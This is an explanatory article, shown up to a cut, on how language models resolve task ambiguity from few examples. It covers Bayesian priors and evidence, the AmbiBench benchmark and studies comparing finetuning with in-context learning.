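# Finetuning language models on small sets of ambiguous examples: how it changes the way they generalize

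## Why a few examples rarely settle what a user wants

Finetuning on ambiguous examples means training a language model on prompts that fit more than one task, in the hope that the model gets better at finding the task a user has in mind. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and the text a user gives it is the prompt. The model's output depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives these weights their first useful values. Finetuning then trains them further on a chosen dataset, which can be quite small.

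A model can also learn a task with no change to its weights. If a prompt gives the German translations of three English words and ends with a fourth English word, a capable model translates that word into German. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The few examples in a prompt usually fit more than one task. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) call this task ambiguity in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. In one of their cases, an employee wants commands that create cloud storage for various people, and shows the model two finished commands. Both happen to be for people with Japanese names, and both place the storage in Japan. The next request is for Margaret Richards. Her storage could belong in Japan too, or the region could depend on the name. The model they tested gave both answers, and how often it gave each varied with the national origin of the name. Adding one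 example with a name of a given origin made its answers for names of that origin nearly perfect.

Task ambiguity is different from an ambiguous input to a clear task. If a model is asked whose phone it is in "The nurse handed the doctor her phone", the task is clear, but the sentence doesn't contain the answer, and more solved pronoun questions would not supply it. With the storage commands, the input is clear but the task is ambiguous, and one well-chosen example is enough to show which task the user means.

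Users often leave out details of what they want. According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), they do this for brevity or by accident, and models often answer based on one interpretation without mentioning the others. In the experiments in *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), models could often infer requirements that a prompt left out, but they did so inconsistently. Putting every requirement into a single prompt, however, made performance worse.

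In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often models work out what a user wants from a vague request, such as wanting something to keep a child busy. The models could ask a simulated user questions, and they ranked fifteen candidate tasks during the conversation. When they stopped asking, fourteen models ranked the right task first 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for command-line tasks. Humans reached 48%. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so these figures may well understate what they can do. Still, the same models scored between 81 and 88% on the shopping tasks when the request was complete, so most of the lost performance there came from failing to identify the task.

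### The hawk, the director and the hiker

A smaller example makes the structure easier to see. It comes from AmbiBench, a set of test problems that Tamkin and colleagues built for this purpose. A user wants each sentence labelled X or Y, does not explain the letters, and gives two examples:

- The hawk is in the canyon: X
- The director is in the museum: Y

Suppose a user gives two examples, one about an animal outdoors, labelled X, and one about a human indoors, labelled Y. The label could depend on the subject, with X for an animal and Y for a human, or on the place, with X for outdoors and Y for indoors. Both rules fit both examples, but "The hiker is in the meadow" gets Y under the subject rule and X under the place rule. The user could add a hundred more pairs of animals outdoors and humans indoors, such as a bear in a cave and a critic in a theatre, without settling the hiker's label,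 because both rules would still fit every example.

A disambiguating example, one on which the competing rules give different answers, does help. For instance, once the user gives the hiker sentence the label X, the place rule fits all three sentences and the subject rule does not.

### Bayes' rule and the tie

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, states this exactly. For a rule *h* and data *D*, here the labels seen so far,

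P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) P(h)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the rule before any examples. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed labels if the rule is correct. Their product, rescaled so that the values for all the rules add up to 1, is the posterior P(h | D), the probability of the rule given the examples. The posterior after one example serves as the prior for the next (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026, *From Prompts to Posteriors*), so a learner can process the examples one at a time.

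Take the simplest case, in which a rule has likelihood 1 if it gives every label correctly and 0 otherwise, the form that *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses. Suppose a learner starts with a prior of 0.7 on the subject rule and 0.3 on the place rule. After the hawk and the director:

- subject rule: 1 × 0.7 = 0.7
- place rule: 1 × 0.3 = 0.3

Both rules have the same likelihood, so the posterior equals the prior, and the learner gives the hiker an X with probability 0.3. The examples excluded the reversed rules (X for a human, X for indoors), but they gave no information about whether subject or place matters. A learner with the opposite prior would draw the opposite conclusion with the same confidence. If the user then labels the hiker X, the likelihood of the subject rule drops to 0 and the posterior on the place rule becomes 1, as long as its prior was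 above zero.

Even then, the prior still matters. "X if the sentence contains the letter k" also fits all three sentences ("hawk" and "hiker" each contain a k, and the director's sentence has none), and only its very low prior keeps it out of consideration. Inductive bias is the machine learning term for whatever leads a learner to prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. The prior plays that part in Bayes' rule, so in a textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the prior over tasks determines what a few examples can show.

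*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) also includes the instruction in the formula, as one more piece of data with its own likelihood under each task. On this view, a vague instruction is equally likely under the competing rules, so it leaves them tied. An instruction such as "Label each sentence by where it is set" would break the tie before the first example.

In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) treat the instruction as a prior over tasks and ask how many examples it is worth. In their test case, a prediction problem with five unknown coefficients, a precise and fully reliable description is worth about 106 examples to an ideal learner that has seen none. If there is a one in ten chance that the description belongs to a different task, it is worth only 4.7 examples. Further examples then restore much of the description's value, because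 they show whether it applies.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, pairs of numbers with one number picked out: 2 from [2, 5], then 4 from [4, 3]. Both "take the even number" and "take the first number" fit these examples. On new pairs, the model picked the even number 0% of the time. When the researchers reordered the second pair to [3, 4], so that only the even-number rule fitted, it picked the even number 94% of the time. They scored the 0% as failure, but a learner that took the first number would still have been following a rule that fitted the examples. The result suggests that the model overwhelmingly preferred one rule when both fitted, but usually followed the other when a single example ruled out the first.

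### Preferring a rule and using evidence

Training could therefore change two things: the prior over rules, and the use the model makes of evidence. With likelihoods of 0 and 1 the use of evidence is always perfect, so the second possibility needs a slightly richer case. Let each learner assume that labels are sometimes wrong. If it assumes an error rate of 5%, one disambiguating example favours the correct rule by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. If it assumes 40%, the same example counts for only 1.5 to 1. Here are three such learners, with the probability that each gives to the place rule:

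| Learner | Prior on place | Assumed error rate | After hawk and director | If the hiker is X | If the hiker is Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 5% | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30 | 40% | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.70 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

A and B are indistinguishable on the tied prompt. After the third label, A switches to the place rule, while B still favours the subject rule despite the evidence. C resembles B after training that only raised the prior on place. C looks like a great improvement if the user meant place, but if the user meant the subject, C is worse than B and still favours place after an example that contradicts it. Training that turned B into A would help in both cases.

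To tell the two effects apart, an experimenter can vary which rule is intended and score tied prompts separately from prompts that contain a disambiguating example. If a coin flip selects the intended rule, no prior can raise expected accuracy on tied prompts above one half, because any gain on one rule is offset by a loss on the other. If accuracy improves for both rules, but only on prompts with a disambiguating example, the improvement has to come from better use of evidence.

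On a logarithmic scale the two quantities simply add:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a model of this form to the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. In their account, examples in the prompt add to the likelihood term, while activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activity, shifts the prior term. The fitted sum predicted behaviour on data left out of the fit with an average correlation of 0.98. This makes the split a useful description, but it does not show that a network stores a prior as a number. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) also notes that the formal results linking in-context learning to Bayesian inference rest on specified assumptions and do not cover arbitrary prompts.

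A model's current answer doesn't show how much new evidence would change it. One head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a probability of one half, but the next toss should move the first estimate far more than the second. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the content of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it counts as. They gave nine open models 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts. For an ideal observer, both forms count as 64 new observations. For the models, the record counted as 20 to 53 and the summary as 9 to 151, and larger models were no closer to 64. When the counts were first written out in a reasoning step, both forms counted as 58 to 67.

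Findings disagree on whether today's models are weaker in their priors or in how they update on evidence. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) traced most errors on coin flips to poor priors and found that the models updated broadly correctly from there. *BayesBench* (2026), also with coin flips, reports faulty updating, with smaller models often staying too near the middle and larger ones frequently becoming too confident. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally break Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning, but come much closer to it when they can reason and run code. The weak point seems to depend on the model, the form of the evidence and how much the model can reason, so it would be unwise to assume which fault a given round of finetuning has repaired.

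There is some reason to think that a small amount of finetuning mainly changes a model's prior. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, trained small models on text from five artificial sources and then finetuned them on one of the five. Small amounts of finetuning strongly changed the models' prior over the sources but not their knowledge of each source. However, these were toy models, and training on a single source rewards a shift in preference toward that source, while a dataset in which the correct rule keeps changing would reward a different change.

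### Training on small learning problems

Meta-learning means training a model on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. In ordinary finetuning, each training item might be one sentence and its label. If a thousand such sentences are all labelled according to the place they mention, the model learns that rule in its weights. In meta-learning, each item is a whole prompt containing several labelled sentences and another sentence to label. The labels X and Y depend on the subject in one item, the place in another, and the presence of a negation in a third, and they swap meanings from item to item. No fixed rule scores well across such a set, so lowering the error requires a general way to infer the rule from the examples in a prompt. Researchers check whether the model has learned this by testing it on held-out tasks, which they exclude from training. Tamkin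 and colleagues describe finetuning on in-context examples as meta-learning in this sense.

Under controlled conditions the method can work very well. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer (the network design behind most language models) trained from scratch on many small problems matched the ideal Bayesian prediction after three or four examples. The network learns the inference procedure once, which takes a lot of computation, and then reuses it with little computation instead of working through Bayes' rule each time. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this amortized inference.

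Besides teaching a model to use evidence, meta-learning teaches it whatever regularities the collection of problems happens to have, including how far to trust each source of information. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on problems whose descriptions were right nine times in ten, then tested them on problems whose descriptions were always right. When given no examples, the networks still discounted the descriptions at about the rate they had learned in training, and got only 60% of the value an ideal learner would have drawn from them. Similarly, a set of ambiguous prompts in which place was the intended rule four times out of five could teach a model both to read the examples and to favour place when the examples support two rules equally.

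## How a model chooses between rules that fit the same examples

A language model tends to follow some rules over others even before anyone finetunes it on ambiguous prompts. To measure this tendency, researchers fill a prompt with examples where two rules give the same answer, then test the model on items where the rules give different answers. The hiker in the meadow was one such item, but measuring the tendency reliably takes many.

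### Measuring a preference

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model now long out of date. The versions were davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

Each prompt contained 16 texts labelled 0 or 1, eight of each, and no instruction. In one case, the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for the sentiment or the subject. The model then labelled 1,200 new texts, half positive restaurant reviews and half negative film reviews. The researchers repeated each test with three different sets of 16 examples and averaged the results.

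Their measure is h-accuracy. Let h be a feature that gives every text a 0 or a 1, such as its sentiment, and let f(x) be the model's answer for text x. Then

h-accuracy = (1 / |D_test|) × Σ 1[f(x) = h(x)]

The sum runs over the test set D_test, and 1[…] equals 1 when the model's answer matches feature h and 0 when it doesn't, so h-accuracy is the share of test items where the answer matches h. Because the two features disagree on every item and there are only two labels, their h-accuracies always add up to 1; for example, a sentiment accuracy of 0.9 means a subject accuracy of 0.1.

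A value of 0.5 is harder to interpret. The model might follow each feature half the time, but a model that guessed or always answered 1 would also score 0.5.

Si and colleagues compared each dataset's intended label, which they call the default feature, with alternatives such as length, capital letters or final punctuation. Both models strongly preferred sentiment over length, punctuation and the presence of a word such as "food". On a set of online comments, neither showed a clear preference between toxicity and the alternatives.

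The models differed on tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On these tasks, davinci tended to follow shallow cues, such as whether the two sentences use the same words, while text-davinci-002 followed the intended label. When the label could also stand for the text's genre (government documents or fiction), davinci followed genre on 87.9% of the test items and text-davinci-002 on only 28.7%. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have included similar tasks. If so, later training may have reversed the preference, although the two models also differed in their pretraining data.

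Such preferences also exist for numerical functions. According to *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier work found that GPT-3 favoured functions whose output rises with the input, and that examples in the prompt could shift this preference.

### Pushing the model towards the other rule

Sometimes a user wants the feature that the model does not prefer. Si and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt:

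- **Label words:** they replaced 0 and 1 with words that hint at the feature, such as "short" and "long".
- **Instruction:** they added a description of the feature and told the model to use it.
- **Explanation:** after each example they added a sentence giving the reason for the label, for instance that the review ends with an exclamation mark.
- **Disambiguating examples:** they replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones on which only the intended feature gives the correct label.

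The table gives average h-accuracy for the intended feature, in percent. The default-feature columns leave out the sentiment datasets, where the models needed almost no help.

| Change to the prompt | davinci, default intended | text-davinci-002, default intended | davinci, alternative intended | text-davinci-002, alternative intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words | 51.4 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
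| Instruction | 41.1 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 54.7 |
| Explanation | 53.9 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Disambiguating examples | 52.4 | 68.5 | 65.5 | 51.6 |

Every change moved text-davinci-002 a long way from its 30.5% baseline towards the alternative feature, but none took it past 64.3%. The disambiguating examples had the weakest effect, reaching only 51.6%, even though all eight contradict the default feature. A learner that treated every label as correct would have reached 100%. Even learner B of the previous section, which started from nearly the same point and assumed that 40% of labels are wrong, would have multiplied the odds by 1.5 for each example. At that rate, eight examples would have raised 30.5% to about 92%.

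We can also use the table to roughly separate each model's initial preference from its use of the evidence. If we treat the percentages as probabilities (an approximation, since they average over many features), the eight examples multiplied the odds on the alternative feature by about 2.4 for text-davinci-002 and 2.1 for davinci. The two models thus made similarly poor use of the evidence, and davinci ended up higher, at 65.5%, because it started higher.

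Part of the resistance may come from limited ability rather than preference. In the task with sentence pairs, label words raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on genre from 28.7% to 95.5%. When the intended feature was the relative length of the two sentences, label words lowered accuracy from 27.3% to 22.8%, and disambiguating examples raised it only to 40.1%. A model that cannot easily compare two lengths will not follow a length rule, however clearly the user asks for it. Limited ability is unlikely to explain the sentiment results, because a final exclamation mark is easy to detect and text-davinci-002 still used sentiment when instructions and disambiguating examples pointed to the punctuation.

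According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a prompt cannot overcome a strong enough preference from pretraining if there is a limit on how far prompts can shift the odds. Suppose that no prompt can change the odds between a shortcut and the correct line of reasoning by more than a factor of 10. If pretraining has left the odds at 50 to 1 in favour of the shortcut, they remain at least 5 to 1 whatever the user writes. An ideal learner has no such limit, since every further example multiplies the odds again. It is not known whether real models have one, but a factor of about two from eight examples would be consistent with a low limit.

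Another explanation, from Si and colleagues, is that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task, with less attention to how the inputs map to the labels. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, found a clear case in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, when the task was to name an athlete's sport. They replaced the information the model drew from the examples with information from pairs that matched athletes with the wrong sports. The model kept more than 90% of its accuracy, so the examples only needed to contain athletes and sports. In four other tasks, including naming a country's capital, mismatched pairs made the model fail.

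### Rival tasks inside the network

In the number-list study described earlier, Llama 3.1 8B stopped picking the even number when the examples also fitted the rule "take the first number". Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model.

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Yang and colleagues found heads whose output names the task when translated into the model's vocabulary. On a prompt about the capital of Japan, one of these heads produced "cities". With the number lists, some heads produced words such as "first" and "starting" when the examples followed the first-number rule, and others produced "pair" and "two" when the examples followed the even-number rule. The ambiguous lists weakened the signal for the even-number rule and strengthened the one for the first-number rule.

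A single ambiguous example can lead a model to apply the wrong rule. In one prompt, the task was to name the maker of a product, and the examples were Siri (Apple) and Hwasong-6 (North Korea). Hwasong-6 is a missile made by North Korea, so the example fits both naming the maker and naming the country. Asked about the Bluesmobile, a car made by Dodge, the model answered "America". Across prompts with this misleading pair, the attention heads for naming the maker were less active than in prompts with clear examples, and the heads for naming the country were more active.

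Yang and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and by themselves they show only a correlation. A separate experiment supports a causal role for the correct task's heads. When the researchers strengthened the output of these heads on prompts that the model had got wrong, some of the answers became right. The heads' contribution varies greatly, from about 10% of performance on some tasks to 90% on others. Still, the results suggest that a network can represent two rules at once, with relative strengths that depend on the examples.

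However, a vague prompt doesn't always leave a model choosing between rival rules. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared full instructions with minimal prompts that named neither the task nor the permitted labels. Given minimal prompts for film reviews, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the correct sentiment label only 4% of the time, but it gave the correct label a higher probability than the other label 69% of the time. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the network's internal activity, and found that minimal prompts made little difference until the final layers. The main difficulty seems to have been the form of the answer, so practice in choosing between rival rules would probably not help much.

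### How examples inform one another

The number-list prompts contained only two examples. With more examples, the model has to combine them, and Bakalova and colleagues traced how Gemma-2 2B does this. They blocked chosen routes between positions in the prompt by replacing the activity passing along them with activity from a prompt of random words, then measured how well the model still performed.

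In the simplest scheme, the model processes each example separately and combines the results at the end. When information could flow only in this way, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on two, capitalising words and naming capital cities. When information could also pass between examples, it kept at least 90% on all five. The model passes information between examples mostly in the lower layers and combines the results mostly in the middle and upper ones.

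The exchange of information between examples matters most when the examples are ambiguous. Bakalova and colleagues gave the model verbs to put into the past tense. Seven of the ten examples used verbs that don't change, such as "put" and "spread", so they also fit the rule "copy the word". The intact model still gave the past tense 95% of the time. When it had to process each example separately, accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 93% on ordinary verbs, and in most of the errors it copied the word. Restoring a broad set of routes between the examples raised accuracy to 90%.

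The model represents a clear example differently when there are ambiguous ones around it, in a way that lets the three clear examples override the seven ambiguous ones. The researchers showed this by replacing the representations of some examples with ones formed in a different context. When they did this to the clear examples, accuracy dropped drastically, even if the replacements came from a prompt in which every example was clear. When they did it to the ambiguous examples, accuracy hardly changed. This means the clear examples do not work mainly by changing how the model represents the ambiguous ones, for instance by making "put, put" count as a past tense.

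*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, examined how a model combines the examples in a prompt. Certain attention heads together produce a function vector, a pattern of activity that makes the model carry out a task when researchers insert it into a prompt without examples. The vector for a whole prompt was close to a weighted sum of the vectors for its individual examples, and clear examples tended to get more weight. In a past-tense prompt with three clear examples out of ten, those three received 61% of the attention given to examples. When the researchers cut the links between examples, that share fell to 32%, close to the 30% they would get if all ten received equal attention. In most of the ambiguous tasks, the share that went to clear examples depended mainly on the other examples, and much less on the word the model had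 to transform.

This adding up resembles Bayes' rule on a logarithmic scale, except that under Bayes' rule seven examples that fit both rules equally would do no harm. They did do harm in Gemma-2 once the model had to process each example separately. A plausible explanation is that "put, put" on its own favours copying, because the model is biased towards the simpler rule. Adding up seven such examples would count that bias seven times. If so, the links between examples correct this overcounting, and training could improve the use of evidence by strengthening them. Neither study tested this, and both used small models and simple tasks with short answers.

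### The same material in the prompt and in the weights

Finetuning a model on examples can produce different preferences than putting the same examples in a prompt. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, compared the two methods on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using data in which text length predicted the label. They selected the shortest texts with one label and the longest with the other, then either put 16 of them in a prompt or finetuned the model on 200.

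Both methods taught the models to rely on length. Accuracy fell on short texts from the class whose examples had been long, and on long texts from the other class. In prompts, the effect generally began at around eight examples and grew as more were added. On one dataset, an average difference of about three words between the classes was enough to produce the effect. The effect did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. The models' reliance on length is compatible with the strong preference for sentiment over length that Si and colleagues found, because their test measures which of two features influences the answers more, while a fall in accuracy can reveal the influence of the weaker feature.

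Schoch and Ji then gave the finetuned models 16 examples in the prompt. Randomly chosen examples, in which length no longer predicted the label, largely cancelled the finetuned preference. Examples with the opposite pattern reversed it. This preference, learned from 200 finetuning examples, was much easier to overturn than the ones Si and colleagues had difficulty changing, which came from far more extensive training. However, the models and tests differ too much for a precise comparison.

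Two controlled studies seem to disagree about whether models generalise better from examples in the prompt or from finetuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts in one of these two ways. One dataset described fictional celebrities. After finetuning on sentences that put the name before the description, the model almost never picked the right name when given the description, but it almost always did with the same sentences in its prompt. It also did clearly better with the facts in its prompt on logical deductions, such as concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. The gap was smaller when the invented facts formed a connected body of knowledge, and finetuning alone then let the model infer some facts correctly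 in the reverse direction.

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage for putting examples in the prompt. They used artificial languages, which are sets of strings that follow a fixed grammar. They tested whether 18 open models gave valid strings a higher probability than almost identical invalid ones. On new strings from the language they had learned, most models did better with finetuning than with examples in the prompt. On languages with altered grammar rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original.

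The results conflict less than they appear to, because the tests measure different things. A reversed fact follows from the training sentences, so a learner can work it out. Strings from one grammar don't show how the rules of another grammar differ, so good performance on the second grammar mostly reflects how similar the two languages are. Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the wider disagreement in this field to unequal comparisons, with different model sizes, different numbers of examples or too little finetuning. Natural-language test data may also have appeared in pretraining. On a standard set of sentence pairs, Ghosh and colleagues found that finetuning generalised better to new kinds of data, which differs from both their own result on artificial languages and the pattern in Lampinen and colleagues.

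Ghosh and colleagues also compared the inductive biases of finetuning and in-context learning directly, by checking whether the same strings were easy or hard to predict under both methods. The correlation was positive but stayed below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. A model's behaviour in context is therefore a fair guide to what it would learn from finetuning on the same data when there are few examples, but becomes less reliable as more are added. They tested base models with up to 13 billion weights on meaningless strings, so the results may not carry over to assistants and ordinary language.

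Finetuning can also gain some of the flexibility of in-context learning. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training material in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which they added to the finetuning data. On the celebrity dataset, this raised the finetuned model's performance from near zero to about the level of in-context learning. On several other tests, the finetuned model did better than the model that had the material in its prompt.

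## The experiment with 272 ambiguous prompts

In the tests by Si and colleagues, GPT-3 made poor use of disambiguating examples. In 2022, Tamkin and colleagues tried to improve this by finetuning davinci, the base version of GPT-3, on 272 prompts in which the labels could depend on either of two features. The finetuned model was much better at finding the intended feature, including features that had never determined a label in training. Finetuning on a matched set of prompts without the ambiguity had no such effect.

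The accuracies are weak evidence about current models, but the design is still useful because the test is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how well a perfect learner would do.

### The test sentences

The hawk, director and hiker examples come from AmbiBench, which has six features, grouped into three pairs. Each sentence has a value for both features in one pair.

| Pair of features | Template | Example |
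|---|---|---|
| Subject (human or animal) and location (indoor or outdoor) | The *subject* is in the *location* | The duck is in the canyon |
| Leader (religious or secular) and pronoun (he or she) | *He or she* is in the *indoor location* with the *leader* | He is in the museum with the rabbi |
| Noun (proper or common) and negation (present or absent) | *Noun* *is or is not* in the *indoor location* | Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio |

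A program fills the gaps at random, mostly from lists of ten words per value, such as ten animals and ten human occupations. This gives 400 possible sentences for each of the first two pairs and 2,000 for the third. In each prompt, one randomly chosen feature of the pair determines all the labels. Which of its values gets the letter X is also random, so a model cannot predict the labels from a fixed rule such as "animals are X".

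The prompt opens with one of two kinds of instruction. An informative instruction names the feature, for example by asking for X if the sentence contains a proper noun and Y otherwise. A redacted instruction replaces that name with "category withheld". The wording of the redaction seems not to matter, since davinci and text-davinci-002 did equally well with the invented word "wug" instead. The researchers used two layouts, one with an arrow before each label and one with questions and answers, and averaged the results.

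### People and models before finetuning

The first test measured how well people and models use an instruction. Each prompt contained two labelled sentences that fitted both features, like the hawk and the director, and a third sentence on which the two features gave different answers, so only the instruction could show which answer was right. Each model answered 720 prompts with each kind of instruction. The human participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and each answered a single prompt so that nobody could learn from earlier prompts.

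With the redacted instruction, people and many models scored about 50%, as expected on tied prompts. Several base models scored lower because they often answered with other letters, such as Z. People, however, were right every time when the intended feature was negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people but not to models. But the perfect score comes from few answers, because only 51 people took this version of the test, eight or nine per feature.

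With the informative instruction, which named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six features. Text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, two large models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, came close. All the other models did relatively poorly, including davinci, which has 175 billion weights, and Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a base model of similar size from AI21.

In the second test, the instruction was always redacted and the evidence came from labelled examples. Each prompt contained 20 sentences in which the two features varied independently. The model predicted each sentence's label after reading the correct labels of all the earlier ones. The 96 participants, 16 for each feature, saw the sentences one at a time and learned the correct answer after each guess.

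Text-davinci-002 clearly outperformed the human participants, who did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo and curie, a smaller OpenAI model with 6.7 billion weights. Curie reliably did better than davinci, which is about 26 times its size. OpenAI's instruction training lowered accuracy at curie's size but greatly raised it at davinci's, so neither size nor this training was enough on its own to improve accuracy. In the final version of the study, Tamkin and colleagues added Flan-T5, a model finetuned on a large collection of written instructions. Flan-T5 and the similar T0++ both did worse than the participants, and T0++ was near chance even in the layout where it did better.

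Most of the models, including the smallest, always answered X or Y by the end of the 20 sentences, so answers in the wrong form don't explain their low scores. The human scores may understate what people can do. Most participants spent four to eight minutes on the task, and Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best model superhuman because people may have been tired or distracted.

A model could also follow a rule without being able to name it. After the 20 sentences, the researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 what the withheld category was. The models sometimes gave the right answer, especially for religious leaders and proper nouns, but struggled with the other four features.

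### How well a perfect learner could do

Because the program draws both features at random, we can calculate how quickly the labels reveal the intended one. Suppose the subject determines the labels. A location rule can survive only if location and subject always go together, either with every animal outdoors and every human indoors or the other way round. The first sentence fits one of these patterns whatever it contains. Each later sentence continues the pattern with probability 1/2. The chance that *n* labelled sentences leave the feature undecided is therefore

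P(undecided) = 2^−(n−1), for n ≥ 1

Tamkin and colleagues compared the models with what they call a Bayesian oracle. It answers perfectly once the examples have settled the feature, and guesses until then. Its expected accuracy on the next sentence is

1 − ½ × 2^−(n−1) = 1 − 2^−n

A full Bayesian learner does better, because two surviving rules still agree on half of all new sentences. If the only labelled sentence so far is the hawk in the canyon, with an X, then a duck in a marsh must also be X and a critic in a theatre must be Y, whichever feature counts. The learner has to guess only about humans outdoors and animals indoors. It therefore makes half as many errors as the oracle, and its accuracy is

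1 − ¼ × 2^−(n−1) = 1 − 2^−(n+1)

The table adds a third learner, which always follows one feature and uses the labels only to find out which letter goes with which value.

| Labels seen | Feature still undecided | Always follows one feature | Oracle | Full Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 75% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
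| 4 | 12.5% | 75% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 75% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

After one label, the oracle does worse than the learner that always follows one feature, so it is not the true upper limit on performance. The difference soon becomes small, and every model in the study performed well below the oracle anyway.

A learner that always follows the same feature is right every time when that feature is the intended one and half the time when it isn't, so it averages 75% however many labels it sees. It would still average 75% if it followed the other feature or split its answers between the two. A model can therefore exceed 75% only by using the labels to find out which feature is intended.

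It could do this crudely by remembering which letter each combination of values received, since each pair has only four combinations, such as animal and outdoors. A learner that did this, and guessed whenever a combination was new, would reach 84% accuracy after four labels and 95% after eight. High accuracy at the end of a long prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model compares rules, and accuracy after the first few labels is more informative.

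### Finetuning on four tasks and testing on two

Text-davinci-002's success puzzled Tamkin and colleagues, because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, not to resolve ambiguity. They knew that some of the human-written training prompts combined an instruction with several worked examples. If some of those instructions were vague, the model could have learned to use the examples to work out what was being asked. Training on good answers would be enough to teach this. In their conference abstract, Tamkin and colleagues attribute the success to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI had made text-davinci-002 by supervised finetuning on human-written answers and highly rated model outputs.

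To test the idea, the researchers trained davinci in a similar way. They trained on two of AmbiBench's three pairs of features and tested on the third, repeating this so that each pair was held out once. For example, a model trained on leaders, pronouns, nouns and negation was tested on subject and location.

The 272 prompts were split evenly among the four training tasks, with 68 each. Each prompt contained between 4 and 20 labelled sentences. Tamkin and colleagues describe two prompts for each length, which would give only 34 per task. The two layouts may account for the doubling. If the lengths were evenly spread, the whole training set contained about 3,300 labelled sentences. Each prompt used a new combination of sentences, rather than adding one sentence to a shorter prompt.

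Tamkin and colleagues used OpenAI's finetuning service. The batch size was 1, so the weights changed after every prompt. A learning-rate multiplier of 0.1 kept the changes small, and a prompt loss weight of 0.1 made errors in predicting the prompt count a tenth as much as errors in predicting the completion. They do not state how many passes they made through the data.

Most of these prompts are ambiguous only at the beginning. By the formula above, a prompt with four labelled sentences leaves the feature undecided one time in eight, and one with 20 almost never does. Across all 272 prompts, only about four would still be undecided after the last label. The training set therefore consists almost entirely of prompts in which two rules fit the early labels and later labels show which one is right. A model could not have learned to use such evidence from prompts that stayed ambiguous to the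 end.

The researchers tested each finetuned model on 240 prompts from the two held-out tasks. On all three splits, finetuning completely closed the gap between davinci and text-davinci-002. Over the first eight examples, where the decisive evidence usually comes, the finetuned models appeared to outperform text-davinci-002 and closed part of the remaining gap to the oracle. A small lead over text-davinci-002 could be due to chance, though, because an accuracy of 80% on 240 prompts has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and Tamkin and colleagues report no repeated training runs.

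The gain must come mainly from better use of evidence, since the test covered both features of the held-out pair. It is less clear whether the model learned to compare two rules or to remember combinations. Its good results early in the prompt favour rule comparison, but a direct test would have to check whether the model can label a combination that has not yet appeared in the prompt.

### Why the control prompts could not teach this

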